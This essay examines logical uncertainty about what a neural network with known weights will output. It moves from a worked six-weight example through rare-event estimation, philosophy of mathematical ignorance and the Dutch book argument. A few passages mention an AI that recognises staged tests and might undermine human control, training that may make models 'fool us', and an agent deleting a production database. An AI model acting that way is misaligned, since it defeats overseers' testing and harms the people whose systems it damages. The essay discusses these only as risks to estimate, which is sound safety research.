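# Logical uncertainty about the behavior of a neural network with known weights

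## What remains unknown when the weights are known

A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or a piece of text in coded form, multiplies and adds them in a fixed pattern called the architecture, and returns other numbers. The multipliers are the network's weights, usually written θ. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed afterward. Together, the architecture and the weights determine the output for every possible input. The output for an input x is written f(θ, x), or f(x) once θ is fixed.

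Because f is an ordinary function, its value at a given x is a mathematical fact, like the value of 317 × 482. Someone who has not done that multiplication has all the information needed to find the product but doesn't know it. This is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from information one already has. Developers of neural networks face it every day. A company can have every weight of a language model and still be unable to predict the model's reply to a particular prompt without running it.

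### A network with six weights

Most of the networks discussed below alternate two operations. The first multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, which computes several weighted sums at once. The second applies a simple function to each result, most often the rectifier, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) define multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plainest kind of network, this way in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Nearly all the difficulty of analyzing these networks comes from the rectifier. Without it, the successive weighted sums would collapse into a single weighted sum, and almost any question about the network could be answered in one line.

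Here is a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two intermediate values known as hidden units, and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁)

h₂ = ReLU(0.6·x₁ + 0.8·x₂)

y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

Everything about the network is known, including its six weights, which are 1 and 0 for the first hidden unit, 0.6 and 0.8 for the second, and 1 and −1 for the output.

A reader who has only glanced at the formulas probably isn't sure what f(1, 1) is. The network subtracts the second hidden unit from the first, so the output could plausibly be zero or a small positive number. Such a reader might have a credence of one half that the output is zero, where a credence is a degree of belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The reader can find out by doing the arithmetic. The first hidden unit is ReLU(1) = 1, and the second is ReLU(0.6 + 0.8) = 1.4. The difference is −0.4,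 which the last rectifier turns into 0, so f(1, 1) = 0. For the input (2, 0), the hidden units are 2 and 1.2, so f(2, 0) = 0.8.

Each of these two calculations is a forward pass, which computes the network's output for one input. The reader's credence in "f(1, 1) = 0" rose from one half at first glance to 1 through arithmetic alone, without the reader observing anything new in the world.

From here on, f includes the number format, the order in which the machine adds numbers, and, if the model picks its words at random, the seed that determines those choices. With these fixed, the same input always gives the same output.

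Knowing a language model's weights and prompt may not be enough to determine its output, even at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always picks the token (a word or fragment of one) it rates most probable. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum can change its last digits, and a busy server changes that order with the number of requests it is handling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports giving a large model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts, identical up to the 103rd token. When the engineers made the order of operations independent of the server's load, all 1,000 texts agreed. The 80 texts had therefore come from several slightly different functions that shared one set of weights. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across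 GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues also fixed the order, across three generations of graphics processor, and the weighted sums were identical to the last bit in every case they tried.

### Two ways of not knowing an output

A more familiar reason for being unsure what a network will return is being unsure of its input. This is empirical uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from logical uncertainty with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows the program may still be unsure of the output because a coin toss they didn't see decided the input. Or they may know the input but be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, and they haven't worked that out themselves. They could work out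 the digit by thinking for long enough, but no amount of thinking would tell them how the coin landed.

Both cases are easy to stage with the six-weight network. Suppose a friend tosses a coin and feeds in (1, 1) for heads and (2, 0) for tails. A reader who has done both forward passes knows that the output is 0 or 0.8, and only a look at the coin can tell which. Suppose instead that the friend announces the input (1, 1) to somebody who has the formulas but no time to use them. That person's ignorance is entirely logical, and there is nothing to go and look at. (They could of course ask the friend to read out the result, but the friend's machine would only be doing their sums for them.)

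Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein write that one can know a programming language and a program without knowing what the program outputs. They add that most practical reasoning involves some uncertainty of this kind. Their abstract appears in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that did much of the early work on the subject.

Standard models of a rational agent leave out logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) caricatures such an agent as Alexei, a video-game player whose mind can hold the entire game. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but once he has identified it, he knows which pixels any sequence of button presses will produce. Nobody, including its developers, knows a large neural network's behavior this completely, even with all the weights available.

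### Questions in order of cost

How much of this ignorance a person can remove depends on the question they ask. The easiest question is what the network outputs for one particular input, which a single forward pass answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on estimating what networks do from their weights, runs a public contest on networks with eight hidden layers of 256 units each. A forward pass through one of these takes about half a million multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. A large language model needs far more for each token but still replies within seconds. Logical uncertainty about a single output is therefore real, but running the network quickly removes it.

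One forward pass determines the output for one input, so in principle running every input would reveal all of a network's behavior. Language models have too many possible inputs for this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. By comparison, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) forward passes for each combination of model and input type, using small models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Nearly all possible prompts are gibberish, but it would be rash to exclude them for that reason, because Wu and Hilton are concerned with very rare inputs, which become much less rare when someone searches for them.

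The weights determine the network's output for every possible input, but nobody can write out the full table of inputs and outputs. Questions that go beyond a single input concern that table as a whole.

One such question is what the mean of y is in the six-weight network when x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The two outputs computed so far, 0 and 0.8, are too few to estimate it well. Wu and colleagues study this question for wide networks with one particular set of weights, so that only the inputs vary. Much of the theory of deep learning also averages over the weights, which is a different and often easier problem. Computing the average over inputs exactly is, in Wu and colleagues' words, "typically intractable". The usual substitute is sampling, which means running the network on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the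 results. In their setting, a typical error of ε takes about 1/ε² forward passes, so an error of 0.01 takes about ten thousand, and each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

A frequency is also an average, of a quantity that is 1 when the output has some property and 0 when it doesn't. Wu and Hilton write it as Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where M is the model, C tests the output for the property, and x comes from an exactly specified distribution of inputs. Sampling works well when the property is common. When it is rare, the sample usually contains no instances, and a count of zero doesn't show whether the true frequency is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton chose outputs with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method 65,536 calls to the model, too few for most of these outputs to appear even once under plain sampling. They used the 4.3 billion passes to establish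 the correct frequencies, and even then the rarest outputs appeared only about four times each. Such frequencies matter because people use language models so much. An output that occurs once in a billion prompts will occur about ten times in ten billion, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) accordingly describes low-probability events as becoming "eventual certainties".

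A frequency of this kind differs from a credence, although both are numbers between 0 and 1 and both are called probabilities. Once the weights and the distribution are fixed, the frequency is a mathematical fact, just as f(1, 1) is, and does not depend on what anyone thinks about the network. Someone who has not computed it can be unsure of it and have, say, a credence of 0.9 that it lies below 10⁻⁶. That credence changes as the person reasons.

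A harder question, which involves no distribution over inputs, is whether any input at all gives a certain output. If both inputs to the small network range between −1 and 1, y cannot exceed 1. The second hidden unit is never negative, so y is at most h₁, and h₁ is at most 1. This argument covers infinitely many inputs without a forward pass. The bound is tight, since f(1, −1) = 1. Researchers at TU Wien have a method for neural networks in general that determines the exact range of possible outputs for a given range of inputs, which rules out particular errors with certainty.

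One input and one forward pass are enough to confirm a "yes", but a "no" requires an argument about every input. Such arguments are hard to find for all but small networks, for reasons that complexity theory makes precise. A long search that finds nothing is evidence for "no", but its strength depends on how good the search was. In the long run, ARC is interested in questions of this type, such as whether there are unusual situations in which a highly intelligent AI system would undermine human control. ARC doubts that running such a system on a huge number of inputs would answer that question, because the system might recognize when a temptation is staged.

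This ordering by difficulty holds only for rough averages. Knowing the exact frequency of a behavior would be enough to determine whether any input produces it, since (for a finite set of inputs, each with some chance of being drawn) the frequency is above zero exactly when some input does. But a decent estimate of the frequency might be available even when nobody can find a single example. Wu and Hilton say they hope for methods that can provide such estimates.

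The last question concerns long runs in which a network's outputs become its inputs. If x₂ is 0 in the small network and y is fed back in as the new x₁, a run starting from 2 gives 0.8, 0.32, 0.128 and so on. Each output is 0.4 times the one before, so we can tell that the run approaches 0 without computing every step. Language models also feed their outputs back in, with each new token depending on all the earlier ones, but they have no such constant factor. With the seed fixed, a single run is a long chain of forward passes that must be computed in order. It is harder to work out how often, over all seeds, a run from one prompt ends badly. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They are concerned with agents, systems that act through software tools over many steps and could, for example, delete a company's production database.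 An exact answer requires summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2, a small language model by present standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes about 10⁴⁷ continuations of only ten tokens.

Predicting an agent's behavior also involves both kinds of ignorance. When an agent reads a web page or calls another company's service, part of its next input comes from outside and can't be deduced from θ. The weights θ still determine what the network would do with each possible reply, but this is unknown to anyone who has not worked it out.

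A developer who has to decide this week whether to release such an agent will not have exact answers to the harder questions by then, and may not have run the relevant prompt even once. The developer can still have a credence, perhaps 0.02 that the agent deletes the database when given a certain prompt and seed. The textbook rules of probability don't help in choosing that number. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that probabilities obeying those rules must already assign 1 to the actual output of any computation that finishes. This leaves open where a probability for an uncomputed output can come from and what should change it.

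## Whether this ignorance concerns mathematics or the world

A developer might have a credence of 0.02 that an agent will delete a database, and a forecaster might have the same credence that it will snow in May. Better instruments would give the forecaster some of the missing facts about the atmosphere, but they would add nothing to the weights, prompt and seed that the developer already has. If the two credences concern different kinds of things, improving them will take different kinds of work.

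The argument that they do differ has three premises:

1. The weights, the architecture, the arithmetic and the input are fully specified.
2. The output follows from these by a finite calculation and could not have been otherwise.
3. A person who doesn't know something that could not have been otherwise is not, on that account, ignorant of which possible world is actual.

If all three hold, someone who doesn't know the output is ignorant of mathematics, not of the world. Philosophers use "possible world" to mean a complete way things could have been. The friend's coin landed heads in some possible worlds and tails in others, and looking at it rules out one group. But "f(1, 1) = 0" is true in all of them, so learning it rules out none.

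### What it takes to have the weights

A reader can remember the six weights of the small network, but no person has read through the billions of weights in a large model's file. Someone who has the file therefore knows very little of what is in it. Part of this ignorance is empirical, because the contents of a file are an ordinary fact about the world. Training could have ended with other numbers, or an engineer could have saved the wrong version.

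It can't be all of it, though. The reader of the six-weight network had seen every weight and was still unsure of f(1, 1).

We can distinguish the two parts by looking at how a statement picks out the function. "The network in this file returns 0 for (1, 1)" could have been false, because the file could have held other weights. If we replace "the network in this file" with the three formulas, numbers included, we get a statement that could not have been false. The argument is about this second kind of statement. A computer running a forward pass loads the weights from the file and does the calculation in one go, so its user rarely has a reason to notice that these are separate steps.

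It is a separate empirical claim that a company's server runs this particular file. Operators sometimes round the weights to save memory, or replace a model without changing its name. Even the right weights don't always determine the text, since Thinking Machines got 80 different texts from one prompt. Suppose a reader has worked out that f(1, 1) = 0 and is 99% confident that the friend's machine runs these formulas correctly. The reader is certain of the mathematical statement, but their credence that the screen will show 0 can be as low as 0.99. It might be slightly higher because a different function could also return 0. The reader might raise that credence by inspecting the machine, but not by redoing the arithmetic.

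The claim that everything is specified holds for a question about a function somebody has written out. A question about what a deployed product will do usually has several parts, and the argument covers only the part about the function.

### Whether the output could have been different

The function with these six weights could not have returned anything other than 0 for (1, 1). A different random seed in training would have produced other weights, and therefore a different function. If the processor had overheated halfway through, the machine might have displayed another output, but it would then have failed to compute this function.

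The word "finite" in the premise matters because some mathematical statements have neither a proof nor a refutation. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, measures a person's uncertainty about a mathematical statement by the bets they would accept as fair, and points out that a bet on such an undecided statement would have no defined outcome. He therefore considers only problems that an algorithm can decide. Bets on a network's output always have a defined outcome, because a forward pass ends. So do bets on the frequency of some output over all prompts of 1,000 tokens, because the number of such prompts is large but finite.

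### Ignorance of what a sentence expresses

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker is the most important opponent of the third premise. He agrees that mathematical truths hold in every possible world, but he thinks that someone who doesn't know one is ignorant of something about the actual world.

Stalnaker's position comes from a theory of what beliefs are for. To believe something, roughly, is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Stalnaker therefore identifies what a person believes with a set of possible worlds, those in which the belief is true. This makes mathematical ignorance hard to explain, because all mathematical truths are true in every possible world. There is then only one such truth to believe, and anyone who believes it believes all of mathematics. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*,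 gives the example of Ola, who doesn't know that 5,801 is prime. On Stalnaker's account, Ola is ignorant of a fact about language, namely that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses the one necessary truth. This fact is contingent, because the words could have meant something else. Philosophers call the account metalinguistic because it treats mathematical ignorance as ignorance of how sentences relate to what they express.

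The account is more attractive for names than for numbers. In *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker discusses O'Leary, who doesn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Both names refer to Venus, so the statement is a necessary truth. But we can easily describe a world that fits everything O'Leary knows, where one body appears in the evening and a different one in the morning, and people call the first Hesperus and the second Phosphorus. Telling O'Leary that Hesperus is Phosphorus rules that world out.

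If this also works for networks, a reader who is unsure of f(1, 1) is unsure whether the string of symbols "f(1, 1) = 0" expresses a truth. Whether it does is a fact about the world, so the argument would fail at its last step.

Many philosophers find this hard to believe, since the reader seems to know what the symbols mean. Nuffer (2009) argues in *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information* that the account faces a variant of the logician Alonzo Church's objection about translation. If an English speaker and a German speaker each work out the network's output, they seem to learn the same thing, but on this account each would learn something about a sentence in their own language.

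Stalnaker himself raised a more damaging objection, which Soysal calls the closure problem. It is that the reader already knows the fact about language that they are supposed to be missing. The reader knows a few facts about notation, such as that ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, that "0.8" stands for eight tenths, and that the three formulas define f. In every possible world where all of these facts hold, the sentence "f(1, 1) = 0" expresses a truth. On the standard possible-worlds model, a person knows whatever is true in every world compatible with their information, so the reader knew that the sentence expresses a truth before doing any arithmetic. But they didn't know what the output was, so the fact about language can't be what they were missing.

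Stalnaker answers that a person's beliefs are divided into fragments that guide different tasks. Someone stuck on a crossword may fail to find a six-letter word ending in "mt", yet answer at once when asked whether "dreamt" is such a word. On this view, deduction brings the fragments together. Soysal accepts that minds are often fragmented, but not that every failure of deduction is due to fragmentation, and the small network example supports her view. A reader who has all three formulas on one page and is trying only to find f(1, 1) is using all the relevant beliefs for a single task, but still has to do the arithmetic.

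Soysal's own solution is to keep the metalinguistic account and give up the principle that people know whatever follows from what they know. She proposes that knowing a piece of mathematics requires the computational ability to access the information about the sentence. Other philosophers add impossible worlds, in which f(1, 1) could be something other than 0.

A defender of possible worlds can therefore still reject the third premise as written, but they can accept the weaker claim the argument needs without giving up much. On Soysal's version, the reader's ignorance counts as ignorance about a sentence, and the reader removes it by calculating from information they already have, without any further observation of the world. That is enough to distinguish the developer from the weather forecaster, whatever mathematical statements are ultimately about.

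### Learning an output by watching a machine

In practice, people learn a language model's reply by running the model and reading the output, not by calculating it by hand. They observe a contingent fact, namely what a particular machine did. One could conclude that this knowledge is empirical and that their earlier ignorance must have been empirical too.

Philosophers of mathematics have argued over a very similar case. The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1977 proof reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which a computer checked, and the full calculation was too long for any person to follow. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this use of computers had introduced experiments into mathematics. Mathematicians who accept the theorem are relying on a claim about equipment, namely that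 carefully written programs give true results. According to passages reproduced in the lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*, Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians can know the theorem only a posteriori (through experience).

Tyler Burge rejected this in 1998 by comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof may recall having proved a lemma the day before and go on. She infers the theorem from the reasoning she remembers, and the fact that she remembers it is not part of the proof. She isn't running an experiment on her brain, and she doesn't need to test her memory before trusting it. Burge calls this kind of support entitlement. A person can have it without being able to cite reasons, whereas justification requires reasons one could give, according to a review of Burge's essay collection *Cognition through Understanding*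 in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Burge holds that Appel and Haken were entitled to trust their printout in the same way, because their program did what they would have done themselves, only faster. Signs of a malfunction would remove the entitlement, as signs of failing memory would.

We don't need to decide who was right to answer the question about networks. Tymoczko and Burge disagree about how people know the theorem, but they agree that it is a theorem, and the passage in which Tymoczko calls our knowledge a posteriori also describes the theorem as a piece of pure mathematics. How someone comes to know a fact is a separate question from whether the fact could have been otherwise. Saul Kripke made this general point with examples listed in the University of Washington handout *Kripke*. One is that gold has atomic number 79, which on his view is necessarily true even though chemists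 had to discover it. A person who reads f(1, 1) = 0 off a screen has learned a mathematical fact, perhaps by empirical means.

Burge's comparison raises a doubt about neural networks, since nobody understands how a trained network reaches its answers, but the doubt is about what those answers are evidence for. If a network trained on maps labels a new one "four-colorable", the label is only inductive evidence about the map, based on the network's record. It is a separate fact that the network gives this label for this input. The computer established that fact by running the forward pass, an ordinary calculation whose multiplications and additions anyone could check one at a time.

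Conversely, uncertainty about a physical event can be purely logical. Someone who knows the input and is certain that the machine works correctly can still be unsure what will appear on the friend's screen because they haven't done the calculation. Uncertainty is logical if calculating from information the person already has would be enough to remove it, whether the statement is about numbers or screens.

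### Code uncertainty

Statisticians encountered the same kind of ignorance because some scientific programs take a long time to run. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) discuss programs that simulate physical processes, using data from a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk as an example. They distinguish several reasons why someone using such a program may be unsure of what will happen. The user may not know the right values for some of the inputs. The program's output may not match the world even when the inputs are right, which they call model inadequacy. The user may also not have run the program yet for the case in question, which they call code uncertainty. They write, in passages reproduced in UQ4Covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary*, that it is unrealistic to treat a program's output as known before anyone runs it, and that where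 running every case is impractical, "uncertainty about code output needs to be acknowledged".

For a network that sorts photographs, model inadequacy would be the gap between the network's label and what is in the picture, while code uncertainty is uncertainty about which label the network will give. Only code uncertainty is the subject here. An owner who has run the network on every photograph has no code uncertainty about those photographs, even if every label is wrong.

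Code uncertainty also extends beyond single outputs, as the documentation of the software package mogp-emulator explains. An emulator is a statistical stand-in, often a Gaussian process, for a slow program. It gives a probability distribution for the program's output at any input. If the outputs are uncertain, so is their average over a range of inputs. O'Hagan, Kennedy and Oakley (1999) had already described both layers of the problem. Experts supply a distribution for the unknown inputs, which implies a distribution for the output. Because the program is too complex to run often enough, statisticians have to infer that implied distribution. The uncertainty about the inputs is empirical and the uncertainty about the implied distribution is logical, although the paper doesn't use those words.

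Researchers in this literature usually reduce code uncertainty by running the program at selected inputs and interpolating, mostly without examining how the program works. Logical uncertainty differs in emphasis because it also includes whatever a person could learn by reading the code. For instance, the upper bound on the six-weight network's output came from the formulas, without running the network.

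Machine learning usually divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself and remains however much one learns, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Code uncertainty isn't aleatoric, because a deterministic computer model has no natural source of variation, as Wilkinson (2013) notes in the lecture slides *GPs for UQ in DACE*. It is epistemic in the broad sense, since the reader doesn't know the output. But MacFie observes that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty refers to physical states about which someone lacks data. In machine learning, the missing data are normally training data, and the uncertainty is about which weights they support.

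The formula that researchers often use for the split makes the gap visible. For a fixed input x and a quantity y to be predicted, it divides the variance of y into two terms:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ])

The outer average and outer variance are taken over the weights θ that remain possible given the data. The first term is the aleatoric part, the scatter that remains once the weights are known. The second is the epistemic part, the variation in the expected output across possible weights. Let y be the output of the six-weight network for the input (1, 1). The first term is zero because the network is deterministic, and the second is zero because the weights are known. The formula therefore gives no uncertainty, yet the reader at first glance had a credence of one half that the output was zero. The formula is correct, but using it requires already having computed E[y | θ], which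 here means doing the forward pass that the reader hadn't done.

### A forecast that mixes the two

Most practical forecasts about a network contain both kinds of uncertainty, which a simple numerical example can separate. Suppose a company knows that 10% of the inputs its network will receive in deployment are of type B, that the network treats all type B inputs alike, and that it behaves well on all other inputs. Nobody has run the network on a type B input, but based on experience with similar networks, the engineers have a credence of 0.2 that it misbehaves on them. They therefore assign a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the next input leading to misbehavior.

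An engineer then runs the network on an input of type B. If it misbehaves, the forecast rises to 0.1, and if it behaves well, the forecast drops to 0. In the first case, the remaining uncertainty is entirely empirical, because it depends on what the next user will send, and more computing on the same weights won't reduce it. If the engineers had instead first seen that the next input was of type B, the forecast would have risen from 0.02 to 0.2, and the remaining uncertainty would have been entirely logical.

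The final 0.02 is the risk for the next input, but it does not determine the risk over many inputs. A second network that is known to misbehave on a random 2% of inputs also has a forecast of 0.02 for the next input. Over 1,000 independent inputs it will almost certainly misbehave about 20 times, and the chance that it never does is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. For the network with the unexamined type B, the chance of no misbehavior in 1,000 inputs is about 0.8, and the alternative is around 100 failures. Multiplying 0.98 by itself a thousand times would be a mistake for this network, because the forecasts for all 1,000 inputs depend on the same unanswered mathematical question.

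Multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 also assumes that whether B arrives is independent of how the network treats it. Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes this kind of probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power, who can bet on both empirical and logical facts. The gambler might put 52% on one side winning the next election and 50% on the trillionth digit of π being even, with no correlation between them. The same independence is reasonable for most users of a network, but it fails when people look for inputs that cause trouble. If the network does misbehave on B and people find out, B might come to make up half of all inputs, and the forecast would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, five times as high.

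### Samples for the inputs, structure for the model

Reasoning about the weights could not have produced the company's 10%. Winer makes the same point about chatbots, saying that the only way to find out how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice is to look at what they ask. He proposes learning the distribution of inputs from samples but working out the model's behavior from its structure, without assuming that its behavior on unseen inputs resembles its behavior on tested ones.

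In Winer's simplest example, the inputs come from a Gaussian with known variance and unknown mean. Given T samples, one can run the model on each and average the outputs, or use the samples only to estimate the mean and then calculate the model's average output over a Gaussian with that mean. The expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T with both methods, but Winer notes that the second has a smaller constant. For the first hidden unit of the small network, ReLU(x₁), with an input variance of 1 and a true mean of 0, averaging the outputs gives a squared error of about 0.34/T, because the variance of ReLU(x₁) is about 0.34. The sample mean has a squared error of 1/T, and near zero a small error in the mean shifts the calculated average by half as much, so the second method's squared error is about 0.25/T. It therefore needs about a quarter fewer samples for the same accuracy. This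 saving depends on the inputs being Gaussian. If they aren't, the calculation can converge to a wrong answer, whereas averaging the outputs would still converge to the right one. Winer accepts that some prior assumption about the form of the distribution is probably necessary, and says that ARC has spent very little time on these problems so far.

The proposal needs a further reason beyond the distinction between logical and empirical uncertainty, because forward passes on random inputs are samples too, and they are good evidence about a mathematical average. Winer's reason for not relying on them is that training has heavily optimized the model's weights "to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us". A model that behaves well on every input its developers try may therefore have been selected to do so. Nothing has optimized the habits of the people who send the inputs in this way, so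 a sample of their questions about homework, for example, is probably a fair guide to the rest.

Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the data. This exception could be large for a public chatbot, because some of its users are trying to make it misbehave.

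## Why standard probability theory demands logical omniscience

The engineers' credence of 0.2 that their network misbehaves on type B inputs was a reasonable guess, but it violates the axioms of probability. They knew the weights, and the weights imply either that the network misbehaves on those inputs or that it doesn't. Credences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent, and a coherent person who is certain of the weights has a credence of 1 in whichever is true. In general, coherence requires being certain of everything that follows logically from what one is certain of, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

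### From the axioms to the output

There are three axioms:

1. No statement has a credence below 0.
2. Every logical truth has a credence of 1.
3. If two statements can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences.

The second axiom looks harmless when the logical truth is "it will rain or it won't". With the third, it means that the credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1, so no credence can exceed 1. Now suppose that A implies B. Then A and not-B can't both be true, and the third axiom gives

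P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A or not-B) ≤ 1.

P(not-B) is 1 − P(B), so P(A) ≤ P(B). Nobody can coherently be more confident of a statement than of something it implies.

Let A be the conjunction of the six-weight network's three formulas and the statement that its input is (1, 1), and let B be the statement that its output is 0. A implies B. At first glance, the reader was certain of A but had a credence of one half in B, which the inequality forbids. Someone who is only 99% sure of A must still have a credence of at least 0.99 in B.

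*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a starker example. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies that it is, as does every other statement. A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

Logicians ran into the same difficulty in modeling knowledge, even without probabilities. In the possible-worlds model of Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), as in the one behind Stalnaker's closure problem, everyone knows every consequence of what they know. Hintikka accepted that real people don't. When B follows from A, he called it indefensible to know A but deny knowing B, meaning that anyone could argue the person out of that position by going through the steps from A to B. For the network, that would mean doing the forward pass in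 front of them.

### A network written as a single tautology

Weakening the second axiom might avoid the problem. The weaker axiom would require a rational person to be certain only of tautologies, the statements that are true purely because of how they combine simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not". Truth tables are enough to check these. Nobody would then have to be certain of a theorem about all whole numbers without a proof.

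This would not help with neural networks. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and processes the bits with gates, each of which computes an "and", an "or" or a "not". We can assign each wire a letter that is true if the wire carries a 1 and false if it carries a 0. We can then describe each gate with a statement such as "c is true exactly when a and b are both true".

The six-weight network is small enough to show this if its inputs can only be 0 or 1. In units of 0.2, the values 1, 0.6 and 0.8 become 5, 3 and 4. The first hidden unit is then 5·x₁, with binary digits x₁, 0, x₁. The second is 3·x₁ + 4·x₂, with binary digits x₂, x₁, x₁. For the input (1, 1), the hidden units are 101 and 111 in binary, or 5 and 7, which match the earlier values of 1 and 1.4. The output is positive only if the first hidden unit is larger, which a few gates can check by comparing the digits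 from left to right. The first digits are equal and the second hidden unit has the larger second digit, so the output is 0.

The statement "if these gate equations hold and x₁ and x₂ are both true, then the sentence letter for a positive output is false" is true on every row of its truth table, so it is a tautology. A person who is certain of the gate equations and the input must therefore be certain of the output, even if their credences only have to be consistent with truth tables.

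Larger networks differ only in the number of gates. ARC's contest networks need about half a million multiplications for a forward pass, and multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes a thousand gates or more, so the corresponding statement would have at least half a billion gates. It would still be a tautology, and one could check it without writing out its truth table by going through the gates in order from the input and determining the truth value of one letter at a time, as a forward pass does.

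The same holds for the frequency of an output over all prompts of 1,000 tokens. There are finitely many such prompts, so "fewer than one in a million of them produce this output" is also a combination of statements about single bits, though a very long one. A coherent agent who is certain of the weights has a credence of 0 or 1 in it. A credence of 0.9 is as incoherent here as a credence of one half in f(1, 1) = 0, even though it seemed natural for someone who hadn't computed the frequency.

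### A ticket that loses in every possible world

The usual defense of the axioms is that a rational person would not be open to a Dutch book, which is a series of bets that would lose in every possible state of the world. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) defines a person's credences as coherent if no series of bets made in accordance with them would be a Dutch book.

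Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 that f(2, 0) exceeds 0.5. They would accept $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if it does, because they expect to pay out only $0.40 on average. But f(2, 0) is 0.8 in every possible world, so the seller is certain to pay out $1 and lose $0.50.

Someone who sells a $1 ticket on rain tomorrow for $0.40 and a $1 ticket on no rain for another $0.40 also faces a sure loss. They take in $0.80, have to pay $1 on one of the tickets, and lose $0.20 whatever the weather. Anybody can see this loss from the tickets alone, but only someone who has done the sum can see the sure loss on the network. A buyer who hasn't done it has no more reason to expect a profit than the seller has. Ellery Eells made the general point, which Garrabrant and colleagues repeat, that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book of this kind with just one logical fact that the other person lacks.

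Losing to a better-informed bookmaker isn't obviously irrational. People who bet on a coin flip against someone who has already seen the result lose for the same reason, and we would call them unlucky or naive about the other party, but not incoherent. A defender of the axioms will answer that the coin could have landed the other way, while f(2, 0) could not have been 0.3.

That is true, but the argument also needs a reason why possible worlds, in this sense, are the right ones to count. We can't count only the actual world, because bettors don't know which world is actual, and every losing bet would then be irrational. So we also count the worlds that the bettor has been unable to rule out. But a seller who hasn't done the arithmetic has not ruled out that f(2, 0) is 0.3, and it is hard to see why we should add worlds when the bettor doesn't know how a coin will land but not when they don't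 know the result of a sum. The sure loss does show that the seller would have done better to calculate first, provided that calculating took little effort. I don't think it shows that 0.4 was an unreasonable credence for someone who hadn't.

A defense of the axioms based on accuracy, like the Dutch book defense, depends on which outcomes we count. Suppose we penalize a credence by the square of its distance from the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). A credence of 0.5 in "f(1, 1) = 0" then has a penalty of 0.25 in every possible world, while a credence of 1 has none. MacFie cites a theorem that, for ordinary uncertainty, a person is open to a Dutch book exactly when some other set of credences would score better in every outcome.

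The rain example still applies to bets about the network. Someone who sells a ticket on "f(2, 0) exceeds 0.5" for $0.40 and a ticket on "f(2, 0) does not exceed 0.5" for $0.40 has made a mistake they could see without computing anything about the network. A reasonable standard should rule out that pair of prices but allow the single credence of 0.4. Logical induction is meant to provide such a standard by considering only bookmakers whose strategies a computer can work out efficiently.

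### Savage's digit and Good's changing probabilities

The statistician I. J. Good stated the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited powers, according to Garrabrant and colleagues. Leonard Savage, whose work did much to establish personal probability, raised it again in 1967. In his example, someone who must bet money on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012), a reprint of a 1967 essay, opens with this example and proposes a solution.

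Good's own response was to let probabilities change through thought alone. He called them "evolving" and later "dynamic" probabilities, and chess was one of his main examples. The rules and the position on the board determine the result of perfect play, but the probability a player assigns to winning goes up and down as they analyze the position, even though no piece has moved. The reader's credence in f(1, 1) = 0 is also an evolving probability, since it rose from one half to 1 by arithmetic.

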